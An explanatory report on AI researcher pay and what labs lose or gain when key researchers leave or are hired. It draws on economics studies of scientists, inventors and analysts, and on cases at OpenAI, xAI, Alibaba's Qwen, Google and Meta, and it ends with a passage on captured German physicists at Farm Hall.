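Anthropic's stock market filing gives firmer numbers for 2026. On 30 June, employees and other holders had options worth $98.2 billion on paper, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.89. IBTimes UK points out that the filing doesn't show how this wealth is divided. Much of it comes from the rise in Anthropic's value since the company granted the options, so an early employee in an ordinary job could have made more than a famous researcher who joined last year.

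Even an accurate figure for one researcher's pay could have several explanations. She may have a skill almost nobody else has. Two rich companies may have bid against each other for her while overlooking equally good people. Altman accused some companies of this when he said they had decided to pursue "a few shiny names". A company may also pay to weaken a competitor. If a researcher's departure would slow a rival by a month, hiring her could be worthwhile even if she did little in her new job.

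Pay can also understate what a researcher is worth to her employer. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI had not made him the best financial offer in 2023. He said he chose OpenAI because it would put people and computing power behind his work.

### Why a large computing budget raises pay

A researcher who decides how to use expensive chips can be worth a great deal even if she improves the results only slightly, because her value to the lab depends on its computing budget as well as on her skill. If she found a way to get 1% more out of $10 billion of computing, she would save the lab the roughly $100 million it would otherwise have had to spend to get the same result. With a budget of $1 billion, the same idea would be worth about $10 million.

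The lab wouldn't necessarily pay her $100 million. If fifty other people could find the same improvement, it could hire one of them for much less. But if the next best candidate would raise output by 0.9%, the difference between the two researchers is worth $10 million, even though they are almost equally good. Large budgets can therefore produce huge salaries without huge differences in ability. Her contribution is also smaller than the example assumes if a colleague would have found the same method a few months later.

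Real budgets are now much larger than the one in the example. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Altman cited spending on computing as a reason high pay might last.

### What each person contributes

No lab is known to have published a direct measure of how much each researcher contributes to its progress. Lists of contributors seldom show how much each person mattered. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4, but that doesn't show individual contributions either, because a lab could spend the money on a few stars or on hundreds of ordinary salaries.

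Anthropic told investors that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it, according to Mint. An average can't show whether a few people were responsible for most of the progress, and the amount of code is a bad measure of its value if, as Amodei claims, a few lines can be worth $100 million.

A lab could better estimate how few people it depends on by recording who proposed and tested each change that improved a model, then checking how many of the gains came from the same few people. It would still have trouble crediting someone who talked a colleague out of a bad experiment, because that leaves no improvement to record.

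## What does a lab lose when a key researcher leaves?

Comparing a lab's progress before and after a resignation is a poor way to measure what the lab lost, because people don't resign at random. Some leave because their project is failing, in which case the lab would have slowed down anyway. Others leave just after a success, when rivals are keenest to hire them. Economists have got around this problem by studying losses unrelated to how the work was going, such as sudden deaths. If a scientist dies suddenly at 57 and her collaborators then fall behind similar researchers who lost nobody, her death is probably the reason.

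### Close collaborators produce less for years

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 researchers who had died suddenly while still active, out of 10,349 elite life scientists who made up about 5% of their field. They followed these stars' coauthors at American medical schools, a total of 5,267 star-coauthor pairs, and compared them with similar researchers whose star coauthors were still alive.

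After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. The published 2010 version of *Superstar Extinction* gives the same estimate. The drop took three to four years to become statistically clear, and the economists found no sign of a recovery. They suggest that the coauthors were at first still working through the star's last ideas, and that many didn't need a new grant for several years.

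The coauthors seem to have missed the star's ideas more than her connections. Those whose research topics were closest to hers lost about 12% of their output, while those who worked in the same place as her lost no more than those far away. The drop was also larger if the star was highly cited, but not if she had been especially good at winning grants. Azoulay and colleagues call this a circumstantial case, and they couldn't rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

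Ordinary inventors depend on their partners too. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to identify 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, a loss of about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower.

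Most of the lost patents were ones that the two people would have produced together. The loss was greater for inventors who had collaborated closely. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners become more valuable to each other as they learn how to work together over several projects, and reject the alternative that some pairs suit each other from the start. Team-specific capital is therefore hard to replace. Even if a lab hired someone as talented as the researcher who left, the remaining partner would need several projects to get as much out of working with the newcomer.

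Inventors who lost a partner who earned less than they did suffered no clear harm, but the harm was much larger when the partner had been among the most cited 2% of inventors.

### Other colleagues often carry on as before

These losses did not extend to coworkers who had never shared a patent with the deceased inventor. Jaravel and colleagues studied nearly 14,000 such coworkers, in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, and found that their earnings did not fall. They were slightly more likely to be employed after the death and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because it left more money or a better job for them.

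*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found a similar result after a far larger shock. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years it had removed 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others nobody, for reasons unrelated to the productivity of the scientists who stayed. Waldinger followed all the scientists in these three fields at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who had lost local colleagues did not become less productive than the rest, even if the colleagues had been outstanding.

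Coauthors again seem to have fared worse. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), a draft of the same work, estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Productivity didn't fall for scientists who hadn't published with the dismissed coauthor in the previous four years. The published article's abstract doesn't mention the coauthor estimates, so they deserve less weight than the finding about local colleagues.

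German science still suffered badly. The universities lost everything the dismissed scientists would have produced, and they couldn't fill most of the posts immediately. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared this loss with the damage from Allied bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of the buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and it later recovered.

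The studies suggest a way to estimate what a lab loses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 500 researchers and one of them does as much valuable work as ten of the others. She leaves, and 20 close collaborators each become 8% less productive. Their combined loss equals the work of 1.6 ordinary researchers. Adding her own ten, the lab loses the work of 11.6 ordinary researchers out of the equivalent of 509, or a little over 2% of its research. Most of that is her own work. If the studies are a good guide, a lab should worry mainly about losing her work and about the effect on the few people who worked closely with her.

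### A departure can make room for other ideas

A star scientist can also hold other people back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the narrow research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the field than they otherwise would have, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Some of the stars had been ill for some time, but the main results also held for sudden deaths.

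The second effect was at least as important, because collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles to begin with. Within five years the newcomers had fully made up for the decline. Their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and drew more on recent research and less on the star's work. The economists found little sign that the stars had used their power over funding or journals to keep newcomers out. They think outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge a leading figure while she was alive.

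Something similar could happen inside an AI lab. When a senior researcher with strong views about which methods deserve computing power leaves, her colleagues may get to test an approach she had rejected. But the newcomers in biology could be at any university, and the field as a whole benefited. If an AI researcher's exit encourages new ideas at another company, her old lab is still worse off.

### What carries over to AI labs

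Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to "big science" fields such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI fits this description quite well. Hundreds of people at a lab may contribute to one model and share the same chips, whereas biologists mostly work in small groups that can change direction on their own.

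Shared computing power could make a departure less damaging or more so. If a researcher was using 5% of the lab's chips for her experiments, her colleagues can use those chips the next day, so the lab loses only the difference between her ideas and the next best ones. But if she decided what went into the main training run, a bad choice by her successor would spoil the work of everyone on the project. None of the four groups of studies measured this kind of loss, because they counted individuals' papers or patents.

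The effect of a departure should also show up sooner in AI than in biology, where a project can take years. In the patent study, the decline was less gradual in technologies where inventions follow each other quickly, though it lasted just as long. Even so, a lab's first model after a researcher resigns may be largely that researcher's work, so the second is a better test of the departure's effect.

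For the colleagues who stay, losing a researcher to a rival lab is much like losing one to death, because it usually ends their work together. Professors who change universities can keep writing papers with their former co-authors. Jaravel and colleagues traced teams across different patent owners and found that inventors, too, often keep collaborating after a move. Two AI researchers at competing labs can't do this if both employers keep their methods secret. Unlike a death, a resignation can be reversed, but it may also do more damage, because the researcher can persuade colleagues to follow.

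### OpenAI kept its position after losing leaders

OpenAI has lost senior researchers several times. Anthropic's founders began to leave in 2020, but just over two years later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which most people in the field considered the best language model available. It could hardly have done this if losing that group had crippled the company. OpenAI might have finished GPT-4 sooner if they had stayed, but there is no comparable case to test this against. The departures may have hurt OpenAI more by creating a competitor.

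OpenAI came close to a far bigger loss in November 2023. Its board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit and join him at Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI announced an agreement to bring back Altman, who still runs the company, and the mass departure never happened.

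The episode therefore can't show what OpenAI would have lost. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models and the chips to run them, so the employees could probably have resumed much of their work there, while OpenAI would have kept its code but lost almost everyone who understood it. The episode does show that departures can be linked, whereas the studies of deaths mostly measure the loss of one person at a time. A lab that plans only for single resignations could be badly unprepared if a dispute drives out a whole team.

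Several leaders left the following year. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned in May 2024, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure in September. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that month. Sutskever had been gone only four months, so o1 is weak evidence of how well the company could do without him. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, 15 months after his exit, and is better evidence that OpenAI could still build leading models. But by then the company had hired many more people and bought much more computing power, either of which could have hidden any harm from the departures.

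Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former OpenAI colleagues. It launched in February 2025, and in January 2026 two of its other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI. They already knew how to work with people there, so OpenAI may have recovered some team-specific capital that an equally talented stranger couldn't have brought. The loss was probably more serious for Thinking Machines. A small, young company has fewer people who can take over a founder's work, and has probably written down less of that work.

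Google's history is harder to interpret. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper had left by 2023, when Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Its Gemini models later became competitive with the best, which suggests that it could manage without the transformer's inventors. But by then it had paid heavily to bring back one of them, Shazeer, so its managers evidently thought they needed him.

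### Alibaba's Qwen team

Junyang Lin was the technical lead of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. In March 2026 he announced that he was stepping down, in a short post that gave no reason, according to Mint's *Alibaba Qwen tech lead Junyang Lin quits in surprise resignation*. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that several core members followed him, including Binyuan Hui, who worked on Qwen's coding models, and Bowen Yu, who worked on post-training. Post-training is the later stage in which a lab teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. A number of younger researchers reportedly quit the same day.

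Alibaba had released four small Qwen 3.5 models at the start of that week, and they had attracted a lot of interest, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Büyük AI duyurusundan sonra Alibaba Qwen'in lideri istifa etti*. The same article quotes Chen Cheng, a Qwen contributor, who wrote to Lin that he knew leaving had not been Lin's choice. If so, Lin may have been pushed out for reasons that had little to do with the models' quality. Neither Lin nor Alibaba had explained the departure when Mint reported it.

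In response, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set up a task force for foundation models, which he leads with two other executives, and promised to spend more on AI. Later, after several reorganisations during the year, the company made the researcher Dayiheng Liu head of Qwen's language models, two employees told The Information (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). Reorganisations take time that researchers would otherwise spend on models, and the studies of scientists and inventors weren't designed to measure that lost time.

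By August 2026, Lin had started Pragmatik Labs, which plans to build AI agents for office work and for robots, according to *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company's investors include Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors. Lin had set up a robotics team inside Qwen the year before he left, so Alibaba may have lost its best advocate for robotics research as well as a manager.

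On 27 November, Alibaba's Qwen team denied a rumour that its post-training chief, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the online publisher responsible, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Alibaba therefore still has somebody in charge of the area Bowen Yu worked on, though the work may not be going as well as before. The threat to sue suggests that even a false report of a departure can do harm, for example by making recruits or employees doubt the team's future.

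If Qwen does fall behind, Lin's exit will be an obvious explanation, but a shortage of chips could also be a cause. In January, before he left, Lin told a forum in Beijing that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of computing to research on its next generation of models, while "we are stretched thin" by the demands of existing customers. DonanımHaber reports that he put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at below 20%. The shortage could also persuade Qwen's best researchers to leave.

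### Did xAI decline because its founders left?

This problem is called reverse causation, meaning that the supposed effect is really the cause. It is especially clear at xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 with 11 co-founders. All 11 have reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

Some of them led technical work central to a frontier lab, and xAI lost them within about eight months. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025. Tony Wu, who was responsible for the company's foundation models and their reasoning abilities, announced his exit in February 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, told people in March that he was leaving.

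In March, after nine of the 11 co-founders had left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Fortune (2026). If he was right, the problems came before the departures, and the founders may have left because of them or because Musk blamed the founders. But his comment is weak evidence about which came first, because he made it after most of the exits and had a reason to present them as part of a plan.

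A departure for personal reasons would be closer to the sudden deaths in those studies. One example is Greg Yang, who stepped down from xAI in January 2026 after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Yang said the symptoms had become noticeable only after he pushed himself hard building xAI, and he stayed on as an informal adviser. Two more co-founders also left within a month, so nobody could separate the effect of his departure from theirs.

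The company was changing in other ways at the same time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February. That month Musk also reorganised it into four areas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A later model could be worse because the founders had left, or better because the new owner paid for more chips, and the two effects could cancel out.

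To check for reverse causation, Jaravel and colleagues looked at the years before each death. The co-inventors' earnings and patents had followed the same path as the comparison group's, and the two groups diverged only after the death. An outsider could similarly check whether an AI lab was already losing ground to its competitors before its researchers resigned. If it was, the resignations can't explain the whole decline. But public test results measure only released models, and a researcher may know that the next one is in trouble months before anybody outside can see it.

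There are also far too few cases to measure the effect of a departure. The patent study covered 4,714 deaths, while only a handful of labs train frontier models, and each releases a few major ones a year. If a leader's exit made a lab 8% slower, a model that would have taken 12 months would take about 13. Labs delay releases by a month for many other reasons, such as late chip deliveries or extra safety tests, so nobody outside the lab would notice the loss. OpenAI's continued success is therefore good evidence that a rich lab can survive losing its leaders, but each departure could still have delayed its work by weeks or months.

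## How much does a rival gain by hiring a key researcher?

A rival may gain less than the researcher's old lab loses. It gets her future work, but she may do worse without her old colleagues and tools, and her new colleagues may not take up her ideas. Economists and management researchers have studied both problems in older industries. They mostly use patents to find out whether companies learn from the people they hire, because a patent lists its inventor, its owner and the earlier patents it builds on.

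Suppose an engineer patents several chip designs at one company, and her name later appears on another company's patent. She has probably changed employers. A researcher can then count how often the new company's patents cite her earlier ones. If the number rises after she arrives, the company has probably learned something from her.

### Engineers who moved abroad

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) used this method to study engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The engineers were more likely to pass on knowledge when the new employer relied less on its own earlier work, when their expertise was far from the employer's, and when they worked outside its core technologies. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country.

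A companion study by the same team, *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), looked at the chip industries of Korea and Taiwan. Neither country received any American semiconductor patents in 1983, but in 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, compared with 155 for Germany. The team searched two decades of patents for engineers who had patented first in the United States and then in Korea or Taiwan, and selected 28. These engineers filed 72 patents before they moved and 82 afterwards. Their later patents built on the work of their old American employers, judging by a comparison with similar patents they could have cited but didn't.

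Interviews in Korea and Taiwan suggested that such engineers had played a significant part in catching up. But 28 people can't explain the whole rise, and the companies also learned through their American subsidiaries.

If AI is similar, a company new to the frontier has more to gain from a recruit than a lab that already trains comparable models, because it has more to learn from her. The established lab may be able to use what she knows sooner, though, since Collins found that laser builders with more expertise needed fewer visits to learn the technique.

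### Does the knowledge spread beyond the recruit?

A company may hire an inventor because it already plans to work in her field, in which case it would have cited her patents more often even without hiring her. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) therefore compared each recruit's patents with similar patents by inventors who did not change employers.

The 2010 working-paper version of *Recruiting for Ideas* describes the method. Singh and Agrawal took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later changed companies. They paired each one with a patent from the same year and area of technology. The hiring companies had cited their future recruits' patents more than the paired ones even before the moves, so a comparison of citations after the moves alone would have exaggerated the gain. They therefore estimated the gain as

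(change in citations to the recruits' patents) − (change in citations to the paired patents).

For example, if yearly citations rose from 10 to 30 for the recruits' patents and from 5 to 8 for the paired ones, the gain would be 20 − 3 = 17.

Hiring an inventor raised a company's use of her earlier inventions by about 219% on average, though companies had rarely used those inventions before. In the working paper, which puts the increase at 202%, the average rate rose from 0.014 to 0.040 citations per patent per year, or from about one citation of a given patent every 71 years to about one every 25 years.

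The recruit accounted for almost half of the increase because she kept building on her own ideas. Much of the rest came from her immediate collaborators. According to Singh and Agrawal's working paper, other inventors at the company accounted for only about a third. The recruit's share stayed high for years, although the two economists had expected it to shrink as colleagues learned from her.

A company in this position depends heavily on its recruit, so she can demand higher pay. If she leaves, much of the benefit probably goes with her. Ideas may spread more widely inside an AI lab, since a recruit who improves the shared training code improves every model the lab trains with it. Her colleagues could benefit from the change without understanding how she thought of it, but they would still need her to come up with the next one.

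Patent citations track the spread of knowledge quite well in large samples, but they are an imperfect measure because lawyers add some to avoid lawsuits and patent examiners add others. Singh and Agrawal also acknowledge that their method can't fully prove cause and effect, which would require something close to randomly moving inventors between companies.

The old employer may also learn from the rival. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that semiconductor companies that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired those employees. Perhaps former colleagues kept talking, or the old employer started paying more attention to the new one. Either way, the rival's advantage over the old employer would be smaller than its gain from the recruit.

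### Stars often do worse after a move

Patents can show whether a company uses a recruit's old ideas, but not whether she performs as well as she did in her old job. The best-known evidence on performance comes from *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), which studied star Wall Street security analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. When these analysts changed employers, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years.

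*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) describes a study of 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. An analyst counted as a star if professional money managers had voted her among the best covering her industry in *Institutional Investor* magazine. When stars switched employers, their performance fell by about 20% on average. Analysts make a good test because most of them worked in the New York area and kept the same clients and covered the same industry after moving, so little changed apart from their employer.

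Some decline was likely anyway, since banks tend to hire star analysts at their peak. But the decline was largest for those who moved to weaker banks. Those who moved between equally strong banks did worse for only two years, and those who joined stronger banks or brought team members with them showed no significant decline.

An analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that his old assistant could have found in under an hour. An AI researcher could have similar trouble if her old lab had better software for spotting faults in a training run, or colleagues who looked after the data. If she moved to a lab with a tenth of the chips, she could also test far fewer of her ideas.

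The comparison with analysts is imperfect because money managers judged them partly on how accessible and responsive they were, and a bank with a good sales team could help with that. The saving from a cheaper way to train a model doesn't depend on how accessible or responsive the researcher who found it is. A researcher's results may therefore hold up better after a move than an analyst's ranking, especially if she finds the method after she has settled in at the new lab.

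A rival may also lose the star it hires. Groysberg and colleagues report that about 36% of the analysts left their new banks within three years and another 29% within the following two.

### What AI job records show

Two recent studies focus on AI workers. Both use employment histories that the company Revelio Labs collects from sources such as online professional profiles, and both identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords.

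Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to identify about 1.2 million AI workers. They examined 3,502 American public companies, 2,189 of which had hired at least one AI worker. For each company they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired AI staff from, weighted by the number each firm supplied. If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 2% of staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 10% did, its AI pool would be 4%.

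They then compared companies with similar materials, equipment and staff, and found that those with a larger AI pool sold slightly more. The estimated contribution was about 0.5%, which in this kind of model means that doubling the AI pool goes with roughly a third of a percent more sales. Earlier studies had found a contribution of 2% to 3% for ordinary information technology. But AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers, so the team concluded that the AI effect was two to three times larger relative to the number of workers.

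The study's main claim is that companies gain most by hiring from "flat" firms (those with few layers of management) and from firms that experiment a lot. Once the team accounted for these traits, hiring from other AI-heavy firms no longer had a clear benefit. However, the study measured flatness by dividing a firm's total staff by its number of management levels, with a maximum of 12 levels. A corporation with 120,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores 10,000, while a startup with 60 employees and six levels scores 10. So the result may partly reflect the benefit of hiring from large companies.

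Well-run companies may both sell more and attract people from better employers, which would produce the same pattern even if the recruits taught them nothing. To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Strict enforcement makes it harder to hire from a state, for reasons that have little to do with how well run the hiring company is. The results pointed the same way, even when the team left out companies based in California, where such agreements are void. But states also differ in how advanced their AI firms are, and the team concedes that it is hard to get conclusive evidence of cause from such data.

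Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, asked whether a company's position in the flow of AI workers between firms matters. They used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to map moves among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They ranked the companies with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires many AI workers from companies that themselves score highly.

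A company with a score one standard deviation higher (a fairly large difference) had an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the following year. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, including its debts. The estimate accounts for each company's assets and numbers of AI and other staff, and compares each company with itself over time. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance.

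Li and colleagues also matched companies whose scores had jumped with similar companies whose scores had not. Those with jumps were afterwards worth about 10% more than their matches, and their revenue grew too. But this estimate comes from only 136 jumps, and by the usual statistical standard the true difference could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 21%.

None of this proves that recruits brought useful knowledge. As the team points out, a company with improving prospects attracts both investors and job applicants. In the calculation that produced the 2.3% figure, having more AI employees was also associated with a slightly lower company value. Few people would conclude that AI employees make companies less valuable, so it would be odd to treat the 2.3% as the effect of hiring from the right places.

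Most of the people in these studies also had little to do with frontier AI. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten highest-ranked American companies in 2022. Li and colleagues' data leaves out every move to or from OpenAI and Anthropic because both were private throughout the period.

The concentration of hiring may be more relevant to labs. The top tenth of companies hired 73% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in the United States, more than a quarter of the best-connected AI employers typically lost that status each year, compared with about a tenth in the rest of the job market.

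### From OpenAI to Anthropic

We have only individual cases to show what frontier researchers can take with them, and Anthropic's founding is probably the best documented. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown was the first author of its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall with more computing power, more data and a larger network. They had already worked together, so the new company started with much of the shared knowledge and working relationships that individual recruits lack.

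In December 2021, less than a year after the company began, Anthropic published experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Anthropic had a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

But OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws, so other developers could also use them. Google and its sister company DeepMind both announced models larger than Anthropic's in 2021. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022, without OpenAI's code. So capable outsiders could make a lot of progress with published methods.

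The founders' experience probably saved them time on what the papers left out, such as which settings to try first and which problems to expect. It also helped them raise money. Investors put $124 million into Anthropic in May 2021, when it had no product, presumably because of the team's record. OpenAI is not known to have accused the founders of taking secrets.

### Why Google and others hire whole teams

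Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, a colleague who had worked with him on a chatbot that Google declined to release. In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and hired both founders and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, and Character.AI continued to operate without the people Google had hired.

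Google was already catching up before Shazeer came back. On 1 August 2024, the day before the deal became public, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous models' answers. Google's models kept improving over the next year, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was among the best available. Shazeer may well have sped up the development of later models, but an outsider can't separate his contribution from that of the many people already working on Gemini.

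He left for OpenAI after about 22 months. Google keeps the improvements he made and whatever his colleagues learned from him, but if he is like the inventors Singh and Agrawal studied, much of the benefit of hiring him depended on his staying. OpenAI gained someone who knew how Google had built Gemini.

Several other companies have made similar deals, in which a buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires the people it most wants. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's roughly 70 employees and reportedly agreed to pay the startup about $650 million.

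A team that already works well together can start at once, whereas a lone recruit has to learn who knows what. The research on analysts suggests that a lone recruit is also more likely to do worse after the move. A licence lets the team go on using methods it developed at the startup. The payment also gives the startup's investors something in return for losing its leaders, which makes a lawsuit less likely. About $30 million of the money for Inflection was reportedly for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

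This kind of deal can also be quicker than buying a company, because it may avoid a full merger review. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, though it allowed the deal. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid such a review.

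Moving with a team doesn't guarantee success. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 of its professionals to County NatWest Securities. According to Groysberg and colleagues, most of the stars among them left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business there.

### What did Meta get for its money?

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the largest test so far of whether a company can return to the frontier by hiring. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April. In June, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group soon recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became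 the group's chief scientist. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million (Wang et al.).

Meta might have learned about its competitors' plans as well as training methods. Scale had prepared data for several of these competitors, and their orders could show what they were working on. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using the company after the Meta deal. Scale said it would protect its customers' information, and nobody has shown that Meta learned their plans this way.

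At least two of the recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that talented people don't automatically make a capable organisation. The cuts are weak evidence about the recruits, however, because Meta reportedly cut mostly older teams and spared the new group building its next models.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, about nine months after it announced the new lab. Axios described it as the company's first model under Alexandr Wang. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. So the new team could produce models within about a year, but Meta had been releasing models before the team arrived. We can't tell what the recruits added without knowing how good Meta's 2026 models would have been without them.

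As with xAI, outsiders cannot make that comparison because other things changed too. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and it reorganised its AI teams several times. If the recruits saved Meta six months and the reorganisations delayed it by three, an outsider would see a gain of only three months and might conclude that the hiring had achieved little.

### What a recruit can bring without taking secrets

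A researcher who changes labs can generally use her skill and judgement in the new job, because she can't leave them behind. She generally can't take her old lab's code, files or unpublished methods, although the law on this varies and is often unclear. For example, she could suggest that a new colleague test a plan on a larger model first. But if she suggested it because her old lab had found the exact size at which the method fails, she might be passing on a secret.

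Even the researcher may not know whether she is using her own skill or her old lab's secrets. She has seen hundreds of experiments, and her sense of what will work comes partly from results that the lab considers confidential. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that property rights "can provide only a partial barrier" to the spread of information when people change employers, because it is hard to define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. Singh and Agrawal quote the passage to explain why knowledge moves with inventors despite companies' legal efforts.

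Just knowing that an approach works can be very valuable. Suppose a lab gives an idea a 10% chance of success. Testing it properly would cost $20 million in computing, and success would be worth $100 million. The expected benefit is only $10 million, so the lab spends the money on something else. Then it hires someone whose old lab made the idea work. She reveals no details, but she is keen to try it, and her new colleagues know where she used to work. If they now put the chance of success at 80%, the expected benefit rises to $80 million, and they run the test immediately.

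The new hire's confidence also changes how the team responds if the first test fails. If the team knows that somebody has made the idea work, it will look for a mistake in its own code, whereas if it doubted the idea it would probably take the failure as proof that the idea doesn't work. New training methods often fail at first because of small errors, so this could decide whether the team abandons a good idea or gets it to work a month later.

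A rival can also learn which approaches are worth pursuing from the products a lab releases. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and published little about how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November and the finished version, R1, the following January. DeepSeek had already published related research, so it may not have needed the hint, but after o1 every developer knew the approach was worth a serious effort.

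This advantage lasts only until the recruit's old lab makes its work public. If she leaves a week before the release, her new employer gains only a week, but if she leaves nine months before, it could have a competing model almost ready when the rest of the industry is just starting.

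## What did states gain from captured, recruited or spying scientists in the past?

At the end of the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all searched defeated Germany for experts on rockets and nuclear physics. Unlike most of the people companies learn from, these scientists had little choice about whether to help. Each country wanted their knowledge and also wanted to keep them from the other three.

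### Listening to German physicists at Farm Hall

In July 1945 the Allies brought ten German nuclear physicists to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, England. They included Werner Heisenberg, who had led the German uranium research, and Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission. The Allies held them for six months and secretly recorded their conversations, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. The Allies mainly wanted to find out how close Germany had come to building an atomic bomb.

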